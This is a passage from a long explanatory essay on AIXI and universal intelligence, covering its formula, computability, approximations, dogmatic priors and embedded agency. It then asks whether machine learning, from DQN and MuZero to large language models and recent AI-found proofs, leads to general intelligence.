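*a*ₖ = arg max{*a*ₖ} Σ{*o*ₖ*r*ₖ} … max{*a*ₘ} Σ{*o*ₘ*r*ₘ} [*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ] × Σ{*q* : *U*(*q*, *a*₁…*a*ₘ) = *o*₁*r*₁…*o*ₘ*r*ₘ} 2^(−ℓ(*q*))

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that would produce a particular history of observations and rewards in response to a particular series of actions. This gives the probability of that history, apart from rescaling. The square brackets contain the reward the agent would collect from now until the end. The remaining symbols alternate between averaging over the environment's possible responses (Σ) and choosing the best action (max), from the last cycle back to the present one.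 "Arg max" means the formula returns the best action instead of its value.

Roughly, AIXI takes the action with the highest expected total reward from now to the end. To form that expectation, it counts every program that fits the past, gives shorter programs more weight, and assumes that it will keep choosing the same way after each new observation.

A case with two hypotheses and two cycles can be worked by hand. Under hypothesis A, which is 3 bits long, "left" always gives a reward of 0.5 and "right" gives 0. Under hypothesis B, which is 5 bits long, "left" gives 0 and "right" gives 1. The starting weights are 1/8 and 1/32, which rescale to 0.8 and 0.2.

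| First action | If A is true (0.8) | If B is true (0.2) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.5, then left again for 0.5: 1.0 | 0, then right for 1: 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Right | 0, then left for 0.5: 0.5 | 1, then right again for 1: 2.0 | 0.8 |

The agent can tell from the reward for its first action, whichever it takes, which hypothesis is true, and it then picks the better action in the second cycle. "Left" has the higher value, 1.0 against 0.8, so AIXI goes left.

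A small change to the example shows how AIXI handles exploration. Suppose "left" gives a reward of 0.5 under both hypotheses, so that it no longer reveals anything. "Right" now has an expected immediate reward of only 0.2, and in a two-cycle life the agent should never try it. In a five-cycle life, going left every time gives a total reward of 2.5. Going right once and then acting on the result gives an expected total of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.6, so AIXI explores. Many learning programs need a separate rule to make them try unfamiliar actions. In AIXI, as Genewein and colleagues point out, exploration follows from the planning itself, and it stops when further information is no longer worth the reward given up to get it.

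### A measure of intelligence

Legg and Hutter used the same ingredients to turn a verbal definition into a number. Their verbal definition is that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". For a policy π, the formal version is

Υ(π) = Σ{μ ∈ *E*} 2^(−*K*(μ)) *V*(π, μ)

Here *E* is the set of all computable environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1, and *V*(π, μ) is the expected total reward of policy π in environment μ. The score is thus a weighted average of the policy's performance across these environments, with simpler ones counting for more.

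Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because chess is a single environment and a fairly complex one. *Universal Intelligence* compares it with a crude learner that keeps a table of which action has worked best after each observation, takes that action 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. The crude learner scores higher because many environments have simple patterns it can exploit. The measure therefore favours breadth much more than depth, and it treats generality as a matter of degree.

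Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because *K* is not computable. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the original measure as unsuitable for directly evaluating real agents and proposes a practical substitute.

### In what sense AIXI is optimal

AIXI has the highest possible score on this measure, but Legg and Hutter built the measure to match AIXI's formula, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. More precisely, Genewein and colleagues state that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights. Another agent may still do better in any particular environment.

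*Universal Intelligence* gives an example of an intelligent choice that ends badly. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks the player "Yes or no?" The player wins the note by saying "yes" and loses it by saying "no". By the thirteenth note any sensible player says "yes", but this time the questioner then shoots the player. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might have said "no" and survived. Saying "yes" was still the intelligent choice, given what the player knew.

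A stronger guarantee would be that the agent is *self-optimizing*, which is Hutter's term for an agent whose average reward eventually approaches that of an agent who knew the environment from the start. Hutter shows that no agent can be self-optimizing in every environment. For example, there could be two worlds in which the first action determines all later rewards. In one, "left" leads to a reward of 1 in every later cycle and "right" to 0 forever, and in the other the two are reversed. An agent that does not know which world it is in cannot be sure of choosing correctly, and it cannot undo a wrong choice. However, Hutter proves that a version of AIXI restricted to a suitable class of environments is self-optimizing whenever any policy is. Suitable classes include repeated games and many worlds in which the agent can always recover from its mistakes.

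In his 2003 paper, Hutter also made a broader claim, that he expected AIXI to learn anything learnable about as fast as any agent could. He gave supporting arguments and partial results but did not prove it.

### What it would cost to run

No algorithm can compute AIXI's actions in general, because no general method can determine whether a running program will ever finish. Alan Turing discovered this limit, known as the halting problem. Suppose a 20-bit program has matched every observation so far and has then run for a year without producing the next one. Its weight matters a great deal if it will eventually produce one, but it should not count if it never will. A computer can run more and more programs for longer and longer, and its choice of action will eventually settle on the right one. But it can never confirm that this has happened, so Hutter describes AIXI as "only limit-computable".

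Planning would be a serious problem even if the predictor were already available. With only 4 possible actions and 16 possible replies, each cycle has 64 combinations, so looking ten cycles ahead means considering about 10¹⁸ futures.

Hutter's answer to the first problem is AIXI*tl*, a version that a computer could run in principle. It considers only programs that are at most *l* bits long and use at most *t* computing steps per cycle. Each program must output an action and an estimate of future reward. A bad program could output a huge estimate, so AIXI*tl* first checks every string of a given length to see whether it is a formal proof that some program never overestimates, and discards the programs without such a proof. In each cycle, it runs the remaining programs, stops any that exceed *t* steps, and takes the action with the highest estimate.

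The time per cycle is of the order of *t* · 2^*l*. A limit of 100 bits, about as much information as a dozen characters of text, allows roughly 10³⁰ candidates. At a billionth of a second each, a single cycle would last about 40 trillion years. The initial search for proofs takes even longer, because a proof about a program is typically much longer than the program. The guarantee also covers only agents that come with a provable estimate of their own reward, so it excludes any agent without one, however well it performs.

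### An approximation that plays games

Veness and colleagues took a more practical route and replaced both halves of AIXI with something a workstation could run.

They replaced the mixture over all programs with *context-tree weighting*, a method from data compression. It treats experience as a stream of bits and predicts the next bit from the most recent ones. Each model in its mixture is a tree that specifies how far back to look. One tree might use only the last bit if it was 1, but the last two if it was 0. For each context, meaning the recent bits that a tree uses, the program counts what came next. If a 0 has followed *a* times and a 1 has followed *b* times, the estimated probability of another 1 is (*b* + ½)/(*a* + *b* + 1), so three 1s and no 0s give 0.875. There are far too many trees to handle one by one, but because they share branches, the program can compute the exact weighted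 average by updating a single path for each new bit. Smaller trees get more weight, which preserves AIXI's preference for simplicity.

The agent uses *Monte Carlo tree search* in place of full planning, as the strongest Go programs of the time also did. It simulates a few hundred or a few thousand possible futures with its learned model. Most simulations try actions that did well in earlier ones, but some try neglected actions. The agent then picks the action with the best average result.

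Veness and colleagues tested the agent on eight small problems without telling it the rules. In Kuhn poker, a simplified game with three cards, it won about 0.06 chips per round, close to the theoretical limit of 1/18 against its opponent. In "extended tiger", the agent faces two doors, one hiding gold worth 30 points and the other a tiger that loses it 100. Listening identifies the correct door 85% of the time, but the agent can listen effectively only while seated and must stand up before opening a door. It averaged 3.97 points per cycle. When they replaced the tree search with a simpler planner that compared only first actions, with random play after each, the average fell to −0.97.

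The agent matched or beat two rival general-purpose learners on every problem for which they had results, and came close to the best possible play. But it needed a lot of experience for such small games:

| Problem | Cycles of experience | Simulations per move | Search time per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 seconds |
| Extended tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 seconds |
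| Tic-tac-toe against a random opponent | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 seconds |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 seconds |

The hardest test was a version of Pac-Man in which the agent could not see the whole maze. Each turn it received 16 bits describing the adjacent walls, any ghosts or food in a straight line of sight, the smell of nearby food, and whether a power pill was in effect. The game has about 10⁶⁰ possible states. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts. It did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, but the published list of rewards includes none for catching a ghost, so it may have had little reason to. It also behaved erratically in long empty corridors, perhaps because it planned only four moves ahead and its context of 96 bits covered less than four turns.

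In 2012 Hutter wrote that these results had finally answered the complaint that his work was only a theory, and he thought a variant might learn hundreds of arcade games. The experiments do show that one program, with no knowledge of the rules, can learn quite different games. But it needed some human tuning, since Veness and colleagues chose the context length, the planning depth and the rate of random exploration separately for each problem. They also thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to handle real images or sound, because training its trees would take too much experience.

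Researchers are still working on approximations of AIXI. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), for example, proposes an agent that predicts its total future reward directly from its history and next action, without first modelling the environment. Genewein and colleagues, a group that includes Hutter and Legg, suggest that training a huge network to predict text may roughly approximate the same ideal, but they concede that no one has yet found practical algorithms that scale up. They compare AIXI with thermodynamics, which sets limits for engines but doesn't explain how to build one. The LessWrong commenter who called AIXI a thought experiment with hardly any practical use was mostly right on this point.

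### The choice of universal machine

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, but this hardly matters for prediction. Any universal machine can imitate any other by using a translation program of fixed length, so changing the machine changes *K* by at most that length. Solomonoff's bound rises slightly, and the prediction errors still shrink toward zero.

For an agent that acts, the choice of prior, the set of starting weights, can be disastrous. Jan Leike and Hutter showed this in 2015 with what they called a "dogmatic prior", which *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) also discusses. A dogmatic prior puts so much weight on terrible consequences for departing from some fixed policy that the agent never tests whether they are real.

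Such a prior is easy to construct. Adding five bits to the front of every program on an ordinary machine leaves them with a combined weight of at most 1/32. A new one-bit program, with a weight of 1/2, can then encode the hypothesis that "waiting" gives a reward of 0.1 per cycle and any other action leads to a reward of 0 forever. After rescaling, this hypothesis has at least 94% of the weight. Even if every other program gave the maximum reward of 1 for acting, the expected reward from acting would be below 0.06 per cycle, so the agent waits.

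Suppose that waiting in fact yields a reward of 0.1, while acting would yield 1. The agent's predictions come true in every cycle, so experience never counts against the one-bit hypothesis. The machine is still universal, and the five extra bits raise the agent version of Solomonoff's bound by only about 3.5. The agent predicts almost perfectly and acts optimally by its own calculations, but it receives only a tenth of the available reward.

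The Legg-Hutter measure has the same weakness because it uses the same kind of weights. On the doctored machine, an agent that always waits would get an excellent score. Hutter had also proved that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter undermined this result as an argument for AIXI by showing that every policy has this property. Given any foolish policy and a rival, some computable environment leads to the first situation in which the two act differently and then rewards only the foolish policy's action, so the rival does not do at least as well in every environment.

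The usual reply is that nobody would choose such a machine. *Universal Intelligence* relies on this when it assumes a "reasonable" machine, for which the translation programs are short. But five bits is short, so "reasonable" has to mean something more than a short translation, and there is no agreed definition of it.

Two papers from 2026 try to justify the starting weights in other ways. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* averages over all universal machines instead of picking one. This dilutes the influence of any single odd machine, but somebody still has to decide how much weight each machine gets, and the resulting mixture is equivalent to Solomonoff induction on some machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* ties the weights to the information the predictor has at the start. It proves that another predictor can do better only to the extent that it already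 contained information about the data. This is a good defence of Solomonoff induction, but it doesn't solve the problem of the waiting agent, which already predicted well.

Genewein and colleagues suggest a more practical remedy, training an approximate agent on as much varied data as possible before it acts. This should help if the data include what happens to agents that do not wait, since data collected only from agents that waited would leave the dogma intact.

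### An agent outside its own world

AIXI is incomputable but uses only computable hypotheses, so none of them can describe a world containing an exact copy of AIXI. This is awkward for a theory of general intelligence, because if two AIXI agents shared a world, neither could represent it correctly. Solomonoff's guarantee would not apply there, because it assumes that the truth is among the hypotheses.

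The formula also places the agent outside its environment. The modelled environment receives actions and returns observations, but it doesn't contain the computation that chooses the actions. A real robot has a processor that can overheat and a battery that somebody can remove. AIXI can consider a program in which some action is followed by zero reward forever, which gives it a reason to avoid that action, but it cannot consider that its own reasoning might be altered or cut short.

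The mathematics does contain a possible stand-in for death. Some programs stop producing output, and since nobody can identify all of them in advance, the probabilities that AIXI gives to the next observation can add up to less than one. Some researchers interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent's life ends there. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) give an example in which each reward counts half as much as the one before. A safe action pays 1 every time. A risky action pays 2 but has a 50% chance of ending everything before it pays. Always playing safe is worth 1 in total and always taking the risk is worth 2/3, so the agent plays safe. However, Wyeth and Hutter are not aware of any strong argument that the missing probability matches a real danger of death. It comes from programs that stop producing output, which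 need not correspond to any threat to the machine.

Meulemans, Hutter and colleagues have developed the fullest answer so far. Their agent's hypotheses describe whole universes, including the agent itself, and it predicts its own actions along with its observations. To include other agents of the same kind, they use a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that answers questions about what a program will output, even if that program also consults the device. When any definite answer would contradict itself, the device answers at random with suitable odds. The oracle allows the agent's hypotheses to include the true universe even if it contains other such agents, which restores the guarantee of accurate prediction.

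An agent that predicts its own actions can also use them to learn about other agents. Suppose two copies of an agent play a prisoner's dilemma. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats its copy's move as a fixed part of the environment will defect, since defecting scores more whatever the copy does. An embedded agent may reason that its copy will probably make the same choice. If it thinks a match is 90% likely, it expects 2.7 points from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting. With these payoffs, it cooperates whenever it thinks a match is more than about 71% likely.

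Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simple hypotheses encourages such reasoning, because a universe with two similar agents takes fewer bits to describe than one with two unrelated agents. Defenders of causal decision theory dispute that the reasoning is sound. They hold that an agent should consider only what its action causes, and one copy's choice does not cause the other's.

The extension corrects the agent's model of the world, but the agent is no easier to run, since no computer can supply a reflective oracle. It also leaves a gap between the ideal agent and any machine people could build. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, observe that AIXI has unlimited capacity, whereas an agent inside a world always has less capacity than that world. They credit Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring with an embedded version of AIXI in 2012, but note that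 it did not deal with learning under limited capacity. An agent with limited capacity may never be able to store the best policy, and may do better by continually revising an imperfect one.

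## Whether machine learning techniques lead to general intelligence

Nobody can run AIXI, and its approximations have succeeded only at small games, so anyone who builds a highly capable AI will have to use another method. The second step of the 2012 argument is that this method cannot be machine learning, because machine learning produces narrow AI and its techniques do not lead to general intelligence.

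Sceptics had three reasons for doubting that machine learning techniques would lead to general intelligence. Most of the labour in a machine learning project went into preparing data from one domain. A method that worked on one problem often failed on the next. And a general intelligence would have to devise its own methods in unfamiliar domains, which no learning system did. The first reason comes from the August 2012 thread. People with more technical knowledge argued about the other two on the same forum the following summer.

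### The Tiling Agents thread

In June 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the AI-safety nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), invited comments on a draft paper. His post, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, introduced his work with Marcello Herreshoff on how an AI that rewrites its own code could keep its goals. Much of the discussion was about whether anyone could usefully study AGI safety before knowing how AGI would be built.

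Jonah Sinick, who had a background in mathematics, doubted that machine learning techniques would lead to general intelligence. He saw no research programme with a reasonable chance of producing AGI. He claimed no direct knowledge of AI and relied partly on three graduate students in machine learning and on Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then at MIT. Another participant, who had been talking to Aaronson, reported that Aaronson thought AI was probably centuries away.

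Sinick thought computers had matched people at certain tasks by combining brute force with algorithms people had written for each task. He asked whether the first AGI could plausibly come from "filling in implementation details of current neural networks research programs", or of current work on statistical inference. He guessed that the first AGI would have many interacting specialised modules, as he thought the human mind does.

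Sinick drew an analogy with *NP-complete* problems, a family of hard computational problems such as deciding whether a delivery route below a given length exists. A fast exact method for any one of them would give a fast method for them all, and nobody has found one. Researchers have fast methods that give nearly optimal answers to many such problems, but Sinick believed they had to develop these from scratch for each new problem. He suspected that narrow AI also needed new methods for each task, while people had something that worked across tasks.

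He then listed six theorems and wrote that a general AI should be able to prove all of them, and thousands more. Two came from topology (the geometrization and virtual Haken conjectures) and two from algebra (the classification of finite simple groups, and monstrous moonshine, which links the largest of the exceptional groups to number theory). The others were the Weil conjectures, about counting the solutions of equations, and the Atiyah–Singer index theorem, which connects differential equations with the shape of the space on which they are defined. These are among the hardest theorems of the twentieth and early twenty-first centuries, and they come from very different parts of mathematics. AI research seemed to him like proving them one at a time. Work on one might help with another, but it would do little to solve the problem of writing a program that could prove them all.

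A complexity theorist replied that the analogy was wrong even about the field it drew on, because a single algorithm already gave the best known approximate answers for a very large class of problems, those where the goal is to break as few local rules as possible. The theorist added that Sinick could call this class just another narrow task, but could keep making that objection "all the way up to human intelligence and beyond". Someone else pointed out that anybody can translate an NP-complete problem into a standard logical form (SAT) and give it to an off-the-shelf solver. Sinick was partly right here, because the translation preserves exact answers, but a nearly correct answer to the translated problem can be a poor answer to the original.

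The most informed reply on machine learning came from a statistician whom the others called Jacob. He thought he was one of Sinick's three graduate students. Jacob agreed that most machine learning research was neither relevant to AGI nor trying to be, but he thought its methods were fairly general once somebody had tuned them. His office-mate, for example, was writing a program to interpret the meaning of sentences and had never taken a linguistics class. Jacob suspected that unsolved technical problems, rather than a fundamental barrier, explained why few systems worked in several domains. Yudkowsky also accepted that the typical paper contributed nothing to AGI, but added that a tiny fraction of papers would be enough.

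### Four ways to contribute

Machine learning could lead to AGI in at least four ways, and Sinick's doubts do not apply equally to all of them.

Machine learning could supply components of a general intelligence. At a meeting in October 2013, transcribed in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, guessed that the easiest route to AGI was "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, imagined Google releasing a vision module within ten or twenty years, and people joining many such modules together like Lego. Yudkowsky wanted to know whether the module would work as the brain does. One plausible hypothesis is that most of the brain's cortex does more or less the same thing everywhere. If so, a program that had learned to see as the brain does might well be able to learn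 much else.

Machine learning could supply theory that outlasts the products. The commenter who expected this in 2012 was right that general theory would carry over, but the examples they named (probabilistic networks, support vector machines and clustering) are not central to the leading language models. Those models depend on layered neural networks, the −log *p* penalty and small corrections to the weights after each batch of examples, all of which researchers already had in the 1980s.

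Machine learning could be a *tool* that speeds up research, including research on quite different kinds of AI. In 2013, Sinick thought it very plausible that narrow AI would help such research by making experiments possible. The tools now do much more than run experiments. Simon Willison (2026) describes a report by OpenAI on how its researchers use coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs. Spending on these agents rose from almost nothing per researcher in February 2026 to about $600 a day by late August. Those figures measure use, and research does not necessarily speed up in proportion.

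Finally, machine learning could be the *direct route* if the same techniques produced general intelligence given enough data and computing power. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, a 2015 LessWrong essay, argued that combining simple architectures with general-purpose learning was a path to AGI, and perhaps the only viable one. It cited neural networks' success at vision, speech and Atari games.

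Sinick's objections hardly affect the first three routes, because a narrow program can be a component of a general system or help somebody design one. The objections seriously challenge the direct route, which needs one system to acquire wide competence by learning.

### Hand preparation and the Atari games

The complaint about preprocessing fairly described the field in 2012. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at DeepMind (2013) observed that most successful reinforcement learning on images or speech had relied on features designed by hand. They tried to do without such features. They gave a neural network the screen images from an Atari 2600, a 1970s games console, and trained it using the game score.

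A program still preprocessed each frame by turning it grey, shrinking it and cropping it to 84 by 84 pixels, partly because the available software required square images. The network received the last four frames together so that it could detect movement. Its first layer applied 16 small filters across the image, and its second applied 32. A layer of 256 units then combined the results. The network output one number for each possible action, *Q*(*s*, *a*), an estimate of the total future reward from taking action *a* in situation *s*.

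The agent usually took the action with the highest estimate and sometimes acted at random. After each action, training moved the estimate for that action towards a target:

*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

Here *r* is the reward that followed, *s*′ is the new situation, the maximum ranges over the next actions *a*′, and γ is the discount on later rewards. Suppose the network values "left" at 2.0, the move earns 1 point, and the best action on the next screen is valued at 3.0. With γ = 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 3.0 = 3.97, so training raises the estimate for "left" towards 3.97. Repeated updates gradually spread credit for a point back to the moves that made it possible.

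The method had a reputation for instability, partly because successive frames look almost the same and because the agent's own behaviour determines what it sees. An agent that favours moving left, for example, learns mostly about the left side of the screen. Mnih and colleagues reduced this instability by storing the most recent million frames of experience and training on random samples from them.

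"Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning" tested one design on seven games. It beat all earlier learning methods on six and a human expert on three. The only setting changed between games was how often the agent saw a frame. It normally saw every fourth frame, but in Space Invaders it saw every third, because the blinking lasers were invisible at the usual interval. This is a very small amount of the kind of hand preparation the 2012 sceptic had in mind.

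A larger version followed in *Nature* in 2015. According to Papernotes' *Nature DQN*, it beat previous methods on 43 of 49 games and reached at least 75% of a professional tester's score on 29. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) slightly overstates this by saying that it exceeded human level on those 29 games. The network was small by modern standards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), which used the same design, reports about 1.5 million parameters and a week of training per game on one graphics processor. In that week the program trained on 200 million frames, or about 38 days of continuous play. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* emphasises that the program worked "out of the box" on games as different as boxing and car racing.

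DeepMind's DQN agent scored zero on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The player has to climb down ladders, jump over a skull and reach a key before scoring anything, and an agent that begins by pressing buttons at random almost never gets that far. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 passed the standard human score on all 57 games in the usual test set, including this one.

These experiments badly weaken the first reason for scepticism, because the preparation that remained was brief and nearly identical for every game. Domain knowledge still mattered, however. Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer, points out that the best image-recognition networks have usually contained ideas specific to images, and that attempts to do without them looked more like stunts. The Atari network also uses one of these ideas, since each of its filters detects the same small pattern everywhere on the screen.

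In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) tested how necessary this kind of design is. They cut pictures into small squares and fed them to a transformer like those in language models, treating the squares much like words. The transformer did somewhat worse than networks designed for vision when trained on about a million images, but matched or beat them when first trained on 300 million. Researchers with enough data could therefore leave out most of the built-in knowledge of images.

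### From backgammon to MuZero

In 2012, sceptics could also have cited history for their second reason, that methods do not carry over from one task to another. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro of IBM wrote TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned backgammon by playing against itself and came to rival the best human players. Others tried the method on chess, Go and draughts with much less success. Mnih and colleagues recall that many researchers decided backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice force a program to explore.

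DeepMind's AlphaZero showed that one learning procedure could serve for chess, shogi and Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that the program played about 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, using thousands of specialised processors. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, then among the strongest chess programs, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Stockfish examined about 70 million positions a second and AlphaZero only 80,000, so AlphaZero's network was evidently much better at choosing which positions to examine. Chess programmers complained that the match conditions handicapped Stockfish. DeepMind then played 1,000 more games under better conditions, and AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6.

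AlphaZero still needed the rules, since its search used them to work out where each move would lead. The programmers also wrote a separate description of the board and the legal moves for each game. MuZero removed the first requirement. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, gave it three networks that learn together. One turns recent observations into a list of numbers representing the current situation. Another uses that list and a possible action to predict the next list and the reward. The last estimates, from any such list, who is winning and which moves are worth trying.

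MuZero plans by running the second network forward several steps, as a chess player imagines a line of play. Training requires only that it predict rewards, results and good moves correctly. The lists of numbers need not resemble a chessboard or a screen, so the networks can ignore whatever doesn't affect the result. MuZero equalled AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It also set a new record for average performance on the Atari games, though it scored zero on one of them, Montezuma's Revenge.

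So the methods carried over, with less human help each time, but what an individual system learned did not. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that an Atari network trained on one game could not play another well, and MuZero also had to start learning from scratch for each game. Up to this point, the sceptics could accept that the techniques were general and still say that they produced only narrow systems.

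### Abilities that nobody trained for

Language models removed that defence. In 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters, to predict the next piece of text in about eight million web pages. Radford, Wu and colleagues then tested it on tasks it had not been separately trained for (*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, 2019). To get a summary of an article, they added "TL;DR:" at the end, an abbreviation internet users write before a short version. To get a translation, they gave it several pairs of translated sentences, followed by one sentence from a new pair.

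GPT-2 used one network for several tasks, with mostly poor results. Its summaries scored barely better than three random sentences from the article. Its French translations were crude, but the researchers had tried to filter out pages in other languages, leaving only about 10 megabytes of French in 40 gigabytes of text. GPT-2 did better at answering questions about a passage, matching or beating three of four earlier systems that had trained on more than 127,000 examples of the task.

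GPT-3 had a design very similar to GPT-2's, but with 175 billion parameters. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) put worked examples of each task into its input without changing its weights. It answered 71% of the questions in a trivia test correctly. It got every two-digit addition right, 80% of three-digit ones and about 9% of five-digit ones. A version with 13 billion parameters got only about half of the two-digit additions right, so much of the improvement came from size alone.

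The models' training text included examples of translation and summary, since web pages contain both. This partly explains how the method works, because a large enough sample of human writing contains examples of most things people do in writing. But it cannot be the whole explanation. When Brown and colleagues searched the training text for 2,000 of their three-digit additions, they found only 17. The model must have learned something about addition that applied to sums outside its training text.

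Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put the effect of scale into a formula. They fitted the average penalty per piece of text, *L*, to the number of parameters, *N*, and the number of pieces of training text, *D*:

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28

The first term is the unpredictability that would remain for a perfect model, because nobody can always guess the next word. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. The formula gives about 1.99 for DeepMind's Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion pieces of text. It gives about 1.94 for Chinchilla, which used about the same computing power with a quarter of the parameters and almost five times the text. Later researchers have disputed the exact constants, but the general pattern has held up well enough for companies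 to use it to plan their spending.

The formula predicts a model's penalty, but not what a model with that penalty can do. Chinchilla's penalty was only slightly lower than Gopher's, yet it scored more than seven percentage points higher on a large collection of exam questions. The ability to do arithmetic appeared rather suddenly in GPT-3. Anyone who expects scale to lead to AGI has to assume that the remaining abilities will arrive in the same way, and the formula alone cannot support that assumption.

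Developers also did more than increase scale. They train current systems to predict text, then train them further with reinforcement learning on human ratings and checkable problems. This combination makes it harder to credit either method separately, though both counted as narrow AI in the 2012 argument.

### The theorem challenge in 2026

Mathematicians had proved all six results on Sinick's list by 2013, and developers train language models on text that includes accounts of the proofs. A model that reproduced one now would therefore show little about whether it could find a proof itself. Open problems are a fairer test, and AI systems solved many of them in the autumn of 2026.

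On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The solution shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours and that a computer has checked it. How much the agents relied on human work is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge proved the harder version, with no outside force, relying heavily on AI.

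The human contribution is clearer in some other cases. In October OpenAI and Anthropic each published a less-than-exponential-time algorithm for 3-SAT, a restricted form of the logical problem that came up in the 2013 thread. Most complexity theorists had believed this impossible. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) states that an internal version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, found the core algorithm without human input. The method is too slow to settle whether NP-complete problems can be solved in polynomial time.

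In November a startup called Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum computers, using a research system that ran an unreleased Anthropic model. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, 2026) reports that the proof came on the third day of a run. The conjecture is partly named after Scott Aaronson, whose doubts about the near future of AI Sinick had cited. In December an Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) describes a five-page proof that the company's researchers confirmed and computer proof checkers accepted.

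Sinick asked for one program that could prove theorems across mathematics, rather than many programs that could each prove one theorem. The Claude results come close to this. They cover analysis, quantum computing and the theory of algorithms, and models from the same family also write software and answer ordinary questions. Sinick also said that general intelligence can construct algorithms across domains and that AI at the time could not. The 3-SAT result is a new algorithm, as is OpenAI's method for multiplying large matrices, which Andreas Maier (2026) describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

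People still posed all of these problems, built the systems that ran the models, and may have supplied the key idea in the Navier–Stokes case. Mathematics also suits machine learning unusually well, because a computer can check a proof and the result can be used to train the model. No comparable check exists for managing a hospital or bringing up a child. The proofs therefore refute the claim that learning systems cannot devise methods in new domains, but they do not show how well the same training works where answers are hard to check.

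### What experts expected

Around 2012, few people who thought about AGI expected it to come mainly from neural networks. Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 people at the 2009 AGI conference. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* reports that a strong majority thought an "integrative design" combining several paradigms was more likely to contribute critically than any single technical approach, including neural networks. The sample was tiny and came from a conference where many participants, including Ben Goertzel, were working on such designs.

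Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed a wider group in 2012 and 2013. They wrote to 549 people: participants at a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants at two AGI conferences, members of the Greek AI association and 100 of the most cited authors in the field. They received 170 replies. They asked about dates, about whether the outcome would be good or bad, and about which research approaches might contribute most to a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Respondents could choose as many approaches as they liked.

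| Approach | Share of respondents who chose it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Cognitive architectures | 42.0% |
| Methods learned from neuroscience | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster hardware | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| A method that nobody knew of yet | 32.5% |
| Systems based on logic | 21.3% |
| Algorithmic complexity theory | 20.7% |
| Nothing will ever help | 17.8% |
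| Bayesian nets | 2.6% |

Developers later combined three of these answers, neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets, to build language models. More than a third of respondents chose each, but the published totals do not show how many chose all three. Respondents chose algorithmic complexity theory, the branch of mathematics behind Solomonoff induction and AIXI, about half as often as neural networks, although 72 of the 170 respondents came from the AGI conferences. Bayesian nets, the "probabilistic networks" that the optimist of 2012 put first, came last.

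The result does not support a sharp division between machine learning and the road to AGI. It was not a very good forecast either, because respondents chose cognitive science and cognitive architectures more often than neural networks, and both have contributed far less since. Müller and Bostrom call their list of options an eclectic mix and attach little significance to it. They also asked only what might "contribute", so somebody who expected neural networks to provide a vision module would have given the same answer as somebody who expected them to be the whole system.

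### Doubts about scaling

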